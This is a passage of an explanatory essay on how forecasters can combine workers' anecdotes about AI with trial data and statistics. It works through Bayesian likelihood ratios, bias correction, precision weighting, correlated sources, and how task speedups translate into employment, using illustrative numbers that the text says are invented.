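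### Which questions people can answer

People are most reliable about what they do. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, the occupation that workers gave matched the official register in 87 percent of cases. Many mismatches were probably errors in the register, because firms often fail to update it when an employee changes roles. Workers also reported changes that payroll records don't contain. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10 percent said AI had given them extra work, mostly detecting or responding to their students' use of it.

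Workers are less reliable about how much time AI saved, since this depends on how long the work would have taken without it. The Danish average of 3 percent is close to that of an earlier US survey, so it is probably a fair summary of what users believe, but the two groups could both be wrong in the same way. One person's estimate deserves much less trust than an average. Workers correctly reported whether AI had changed their pay, but this was easy because most of them had seen no unusual change to explain.

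Workers' answers are least useful for predicting what their employers will do, because workers are rarely present when a manager decides whether to fill a vacancy. The small Danish firms that adopted AI adjusted by not hiring, which no survey of current employees would reveal. Executives make these decisions, but they must guess next year's demand and what AI will be able to do by then. Asking either group for a prediction is less informative than asking workers which whole tasks they now hand to AI and asking executives how many vacancies they left unfilled last year.

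## How to combine anecdotes with data

A forecaster who hears that AI has transformed someone's work can turn the anecdote into a prediction in four steps. The forecaster first checks whether the anecdote would differ if AI's average effect were small, then corrects it for bias and combines it with other evidence. The third step is to work out what a faster task means for employment, and the fourth is to write down which statistics should change if the anecdote is right. The worked examples below follow a million imaginary office workers who use AI to draft reports, and all the numbers are invented.

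### Step 1: Check whether the report discriminates

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a forecaster should change an estimate after hearing a report:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the report is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the report leaves the odds unchanged.

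Suppose AI raises the average output of a million workers by either 5 or 30 percent. In both cases, 1 percent of them, or 10,000 people, produce five times as much as before because AI suits their work so well. If nobody else gained anything, these people would raise the average by only 4 percent. They can truthfully report their gains whichever average is correct, so fifty such stories in the press are about equally likely in both cases, which means their likelihood ratio is about 1. The same is true of five thousand stories.

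Even if fivefold gains are twice as common when the average gain is large, a reporter who needs fifty examples can find them as easily among 10,000 people with such gains as among 20,000. The likelihood ratio therefore stays close to 1.

A report from someone the forecaster chose in advance is much more informative than one the forecaster happens to come across. Suppose 30 percent of workers would report a large gain if the average gain were large, and 5 percent would if it were small. One report of a large gain from a randomly chosen worker then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6. That report would raise a forecaster's estimated chance of a large average gain from 20 percent to 60 percent.

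It is better still to choose ten workers and count all their answers. The table starts from the same 20 percent.

| Workers out of ten who report a large gain | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the average gain is large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 44% |
| 3 | 25 | 86% |

If the average gain were large, we would expect about three success stories among ten workers. Finding only one makes a large gain less likely, but someone who heard only that story would probably take it as evidence of a large gain.

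These ratios assume that the ten people answer independently, which they may not if they share a manager who is enthusiastic about AI. The ratios also depend heavily on how often people report a large gain when the average gain is small. Workers can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down, as METR's first trial found. If 20 percent of people, instead of 5 percent, would report a large gain when the average gain is small, one report's likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 1.5.

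A report can also be strong evidence if the speaker gives something up by making it. Any manager can say that AI has made a team faster, but few would give up part of next year's budget for that reason. If 10 percent of managers would do so when the gain is real and 1 percent when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10. A sacrifice is weaker evidence if the speaker had another reason to make it, as some of the developers who turned down METR's pay probably did.

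### Step 2: Correct for bias, then weight by precision

Suppose one of the chosen workers says AI saves 40 percent of the time spent drafting. The forecaster believes such reports overstate the saving by 25 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A trial has estimated the saving at 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

The first task is to subtract the expected overstatement, which leaves 40 − 25 = 15 percent. The forecaster then weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

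- weight of the report = (1 ÷ 20²) ÷ (1 ÷ 20² + 1 ÷ 10²) = 0.2
- weight of the trial = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- combined estimate = 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 percent

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so the forecaster is only slightly more certain with the report than with the trial alone.

In this example the correction matters more than the weights. A forecaster who corrected the report but gave it the same weight as the trial would get 12.5 percent. One who used the right weights without the correction would get 16 percent, and one who averaged 40 and 10 would get 25 percent.

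Medical statisticians have used this kind of correction for years. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues reanalyzed eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy, only one of which was a randomized trial. They used expert judgment to estimate each study's biases and how uncertain those biases were. The correction moved the combined estimate about 10 percent further from zero and almost tripled its variance. Correcting for bias can therefore change an estimate only slightly while making the forecaster much less sure of it.

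Bias can come from how someone measured an effect or from measuring it in the wrong place. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* writes the problem as

reported effect = true effect + external bias + internal bias + sampling error.

Internal bias comes from weak methods, such as relying on a worker's guess about how long a task would have taken without AI. External bias arises when the people or tasks in the evidence differ from those the forecaster cares about.

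Trial results can also fail to generalize. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that researchers often tell participants to use AI and train them to use it well, which many employers don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. Results also depend on the task. In a study of 758 consultants that Imas describes, those with AI finished 25 percent faster on tasks it could do. On a task beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it.

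Realistic values for the bias in workers' reports are hard to find. Developers overstated AI's benefit by 39 points in METR's first trial and understated it by roughly 21 in the earlier Copilot trial. Those two cases give an average overstatement of 9 points and a standard deviation of about 42. With these values, the report would get a weight of 5 percent, but the combined estimate would still be about 11 percent because the smaller correction offsets the smaller weight.

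### A hundred reports can be worth fewer than two

More reports help only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose the standard deviation of 20 points has two sources. One is uncertainty about a bias that all the workers share, such as enthusiasm for a new tool, with a standard deviation of 16. The other is each worker's own error, with a standard deviation of 12 (16² + 12² = 20²). The average of *n* reports then has

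variance = 16² + 12² ÷ *n*.

With a hundred reports, the second part almost disappears, but the first doesn't shrink. The standard deviation falls from 20 to 16, so the reports' weight rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and the combined estimate moves from 11.0 to 11.4 percent. A forecaster who wrongly treated the hundred reports as independent would give them a weight of 0.96 and nearly ignore the trial.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the general rule. If *J* sources are equally precise and any two of their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth as much as

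*J* ÷ (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. In the example *ρ* is 16² ÷ 20² = 0.64, so the hundred reports are worth 1.55 independent ones. Even a million would be worth less than 1.57.

Correlations this high are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In economic modeling, other researchers found correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. These are correlations between the experts' answers, but the formula uses the correlation between their errors, which can be lower because experts may agree when they are all correct.

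### Weights or a simple average?

The modern literature on combining forecasts began with Bates and Granger (1969), who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They used each set's past errors to choose the weights and found that the combination could be more accurate than either set alone. The weight on the first forecast that minimizes the variance of the error is

*w* = (σ₂² − *r*σ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂),

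where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is zero, this gives the same weights as in Step 2. But if the errors of the worker's report and the trial had a correlation of 0.5, the report's weight would be exactly zero. That could happen if both came from people drafting the same kind of easy document, because they would then tend to be wrong in the same direction.

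In practice, simple averages often do better than these "optimal" weights. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of evidence for this "forecast combination puzzle", and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that it persists. In one recent forecasting competition, a simple average came third for yearly data, ahead of many complicated methods. One explanation is that forecasters estimate the weights from a limited record, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) found that it is usually better to ignore correlations when choosing weights.

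This doesn't justify averaging an anecdote with a trial without first correcting the anecdote for bias. Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate forecasts can make a combination worse, and that combining forecasts based on the same information adds little. A forecaster without a good record of past errors can reasonably subtract the expected bias from the anecdote and then use round weights, such as one-quarter and three-quarters.

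A few different kinds of evidence are usually enough. Clemen cites a study in which most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three forecasts. For AI at work, the evidence could be a trial, a company's own output records, and reports from workers chosen in advance.

AI may provide another useful forecast. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models predict the results of economic studies from the researchers' plans. Across 3,068 predictions from 39 papers, the models did substantially better than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. The true results also fell within the models' predicted ranges about as often as they should. For a question about AI at work, though, a model may have learned from the same success stories that the forecaster is trying to correct for.

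### Step 3: Carry the gain from the task to the job, and then to employment

Suppose drafting takes 30 percent of the million workers' time and AI doubles their drafting speed. Work that used to take a full day now takes 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.85 of a day. A worker who fills the spare time with the same mix of work produces about 18 percent more (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). The labor needed for each unit of output falls by 15 percent.

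The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1 percent. If labor is the employers' only cost and they pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 15 percent, and purchases change by a factor of 0.85^(−*e*). Employment is purchases multiplied by labor per unit, so it changes by a factor of

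0.85 × 0.85^(−*e*) = 0.85^(1−*e*).

| Price elasticity (*e*) | Change in purchases | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8% | −8% |
| 1 | +18% | 0% |
| 2 | +38% | +18% |

The same accurate report of doubled speed is therefore consistent with employment falling by 8 percent or rising by 18 percent. More reports about speed would not help the forecaster choose between them. The forecaster would learn more by asking managers whether cheaper or faster work has brought in more orders.

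The two assumptions about costs and prices raise the employment estimate. If labor is only half of employers' costs, the price falls by 7.5 percent instead of 15. Employment then changes by a factor of 0.85 × 0.925^(−*e*), so it falls unless *e* is above about 2.1. The result is the same if labor is the only cost but employers keep half the saving as profit. For cheaper services to create enough demand to protect jobs, demand therefore often has to be more sensitive to price than optimists realize.

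The correction in Step 2 also changes the employment forecast. An 11 percent saving on 30 percent of the job reduces labor per unit by 3.3 percent, and with an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 1.7 percent. A forecaster who used the worker's 40 percent uncorrected would predict a fall of 6.2 percent, nearly four times as much.

The formula also assumes that AI makes people faster without taking over whole jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for whole jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, at which the formula predicts more jobs for people, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring caused more of the loss than layoffs. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, and with an elasticity of 8, the rise was not clearly different from zero.

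The simulation and the formula differ because AI ended up doing about a third of the work in the simulation. At that share, the total has to grow by about half for people to have as much work as before. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly concludes, in discussing the Jevons paradox, that demand for an occupation grows when customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology can't easily replace the people. But the wages and employment of hand weavers in the early nineteenth century fell sharply after the mechanized loom spread, as Tawil notes.

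### Step 4: Allow for late data and write down predictions

Statistics often can't show a real effect right away. Suppose AI eliminates 20,000 jobs a month across the economy, and that revisions and ordinary fluctuations give each monthly jobs figure a standard deviation of 60,000. If one month's figure shows no loss at all, the likelihood ratio for the AI effect is

exp(−20² ÷ (2 × 60²)) = 0.95,

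assuming the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A forecaster who thought the effect had a 50 percent chance of being real should still give it 49 percent.

If the average over twelve months shows no loss, the ratio is about 0.51, and the forecaster should lower the estimate to 34 percent. This assumes that the monthly errors are independent, but the annual revision can change every month in the same direction. Imas reports that one such revision lowered US payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs, or 34,000 a month over a year, which is more than the AI effect in this example.

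Slow statistics understate a recent effect as well as delaying it. If employment in an occupation drops by 6 percent at the start of this year, a statistic that pools three years of answers will show only a 2 percent drop at the end of it. A forecaster checking a practitioner's report against such a statistic should therefore look for the part of the reported effect that could show up by now, not the full effect.

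Revised data can also change experts' minds. In the first version of his article, Imas wrote that the gains in trials had not yet reached national productivity figures. After those figures were revised sharply upward, he wrote in March 2026 that the gains were starting to appear there. Jason Furman, an economist who had been skeptical, agreed that AI might be contributing. Productivity had grown by 2.8 percent over one year and by an average of 2.2 percent a year over six. But about half of those six years came before ChatGPT, and many things besides AI can raise productivity. The new figures would be easier to judge if economists had forecast how fast productivity would grow with and without an effect from AI.

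Suppose the managers of the imaginary office workers say that AI is the reason they have stopped replacing people who leave. A forecaster could write down the following predictions before looking at any data. The probabilities are invented.

| Prediction | Probability if the managers are right | Probability if they are wrong | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
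| Job adverts for this work fall 10% relative to other office jobs within six months | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Hiring of people under 25 for this work falls 10% within a year | 70% | 25% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Layoffs stay normal for a year | 85% | 85% | 1 | 1 |
| Growth in output per hour rises by a percentage point within two years | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |

A normal layoff rate isn't evidence either way here, because managers who stop replacing people who leave don't need to lay anyone off. The first two predictions overlap, since an employer that hires fewer people also advertises fewer jobs. Multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

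The forecaster should also choose the comparison group and the measure of exposure in advance. Brookings notes that the available measures disagree. For example, several clerical occupations rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it. Trying several measures and reporting only the most striking result is the same mistake as printing only the most striking stories.

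Collecting data faster would shorten the wait. According to The Argument, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time, and economists are trying methods such as gathering data from websites and interviewing workers regularly. Interviewing the same workers regularly would also fix much of the selection problem in Step 1.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

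A forecaster needs a starting estimate before hearing any anecdotes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of such estimates. It covered economists, people who work in AI companies or AI policy, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents made forecasts about the US economy, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress, defined as AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

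The table gives each group's median forecasts. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 percent in early 2026.

| Group | People | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49: overall | With rapid AI progress | Participation in 2050: overall | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
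| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' overall growth forecasts for 2030 were nearly the same, at 2.4 or 2.5 percent. Economists expected unemployment of 5 percent that year, or 6 percent with rapid AI progress, far below the 10 to 20 percent in Dario Amodei's warning. They attributed roughly half of the fall in labor force participation in the rapid scenario to AI, which amounts to about 10 million jobs, and most of the rest to an aging population and other trends.

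On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. AI has advanced quickly since then, so these figures are probably too low now, at least for cognitive tasks. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

Economists' median forecast for growth in the years to 2030 was 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent if AI progress was rapid. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would lift the overall forecast only to about 2.8 percent.

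Karger and colleagues also found that differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario, and another 16 percent was disagreement between economists about the same scenario. So even a completely reliable report that AI can do a new task should change a growth forecast only a little. A report of what an employer did with the time saved bears on the larger uncertainty about the economy within a scenario.

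The survey has limits as a starting estimate. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it. Its scenarios also combined office work with robotics, so two people who both expected "rapid" progress could have imagined quite different things. The researchers acknowledge that displaying historical data prominently next to the questions may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

### Do base rates fail for a new kind of technology?

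Some people argue that history is no guide to AI. According to Tawil's summary, Amodei argues that earlier technologies often took decades to improve, affected particular industries and left people clear roles, such as running the machines. By contrast, he argues, AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior workers in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have also been unstable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median date for AI that can outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Their estimate for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. These shifts are a good reason to distrust any precise date, including a late one.

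The argument is much weaker for how employers and customers respond. In the same survey, the researchers expected all jobs to be automated nearly 70 years after AI can do every task. That gap seems far too long to rely on, but it is reasonable to expect some delay. Brookings reports that the mix of US occupations changed at about the same pace in the first three years after ChatGPT's release as it did when businesses were adopting computers (after 1984) and the internet (after 1996). So far, overall employment has not departed from the historical pattern, even if hiring of young people in some occupations has.

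A forecaster doesn't have to choose between using base rates and ignoring them. Michael Handel's figures imply that about 12 percent of occupations lose more than 45 percent of their jobs over roughly two decades. Suppose the chance for an exposed occupation would be 60 percent if AI really is a new kind of technology, and that the forecaster thinks this is 30 percent likely. Both of these numbers are invented. The estimate is then

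0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 60 ≈ 26 percent.

Taking the argument seriously more than doubles the estimate but leaves it well below 60 percent. Evidence that displaced workers can't find other work because AI does that work too would justify raising the 30 percent. Another impressive demonstration of what AI can do would justify a smaller increase, because engineers have often judged a technology correctly but misjudged its effect on jobs.

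If history were useless for forecasting AI's effects on work, the right response would be to widen the range of forecasts rather than trust anecdotes more, because today's users don't know how employers will react to an unprecedented technology either. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the spread of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 was about a third wider when they assumed rapid AI progress.

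### Can anecdotes support any forecast?

Skeptics are right that anyone can defend any prediction with enough stories, if they collect the stories after making up their minds. Among a million users, thousands have had fivefold gains and probably thousands have given up on AI in disgust, so an optimist and a pessimist can both find many true accounts to support their views.

People can choose statistics, as well as anecdotes, after seeing which ones support their view. An analyst can pick the age group, starting date and measure of exposure that produce the largest effect, or those that make it disappear. Collecting evidence on a fixed plan, as the Fed does for the Beige Book, reduces this freedom for both anecdotes and statistics.

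A forecaster can test a collection of anecdotes by giving it to someone who expects the opposite outcome. If that person can accept every story as true without changing their own forecast, the stories are about equally likely under both forecasts (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The two can then agree on whom to ask next, and on which answers would change each of their minds, before hearing the answers.
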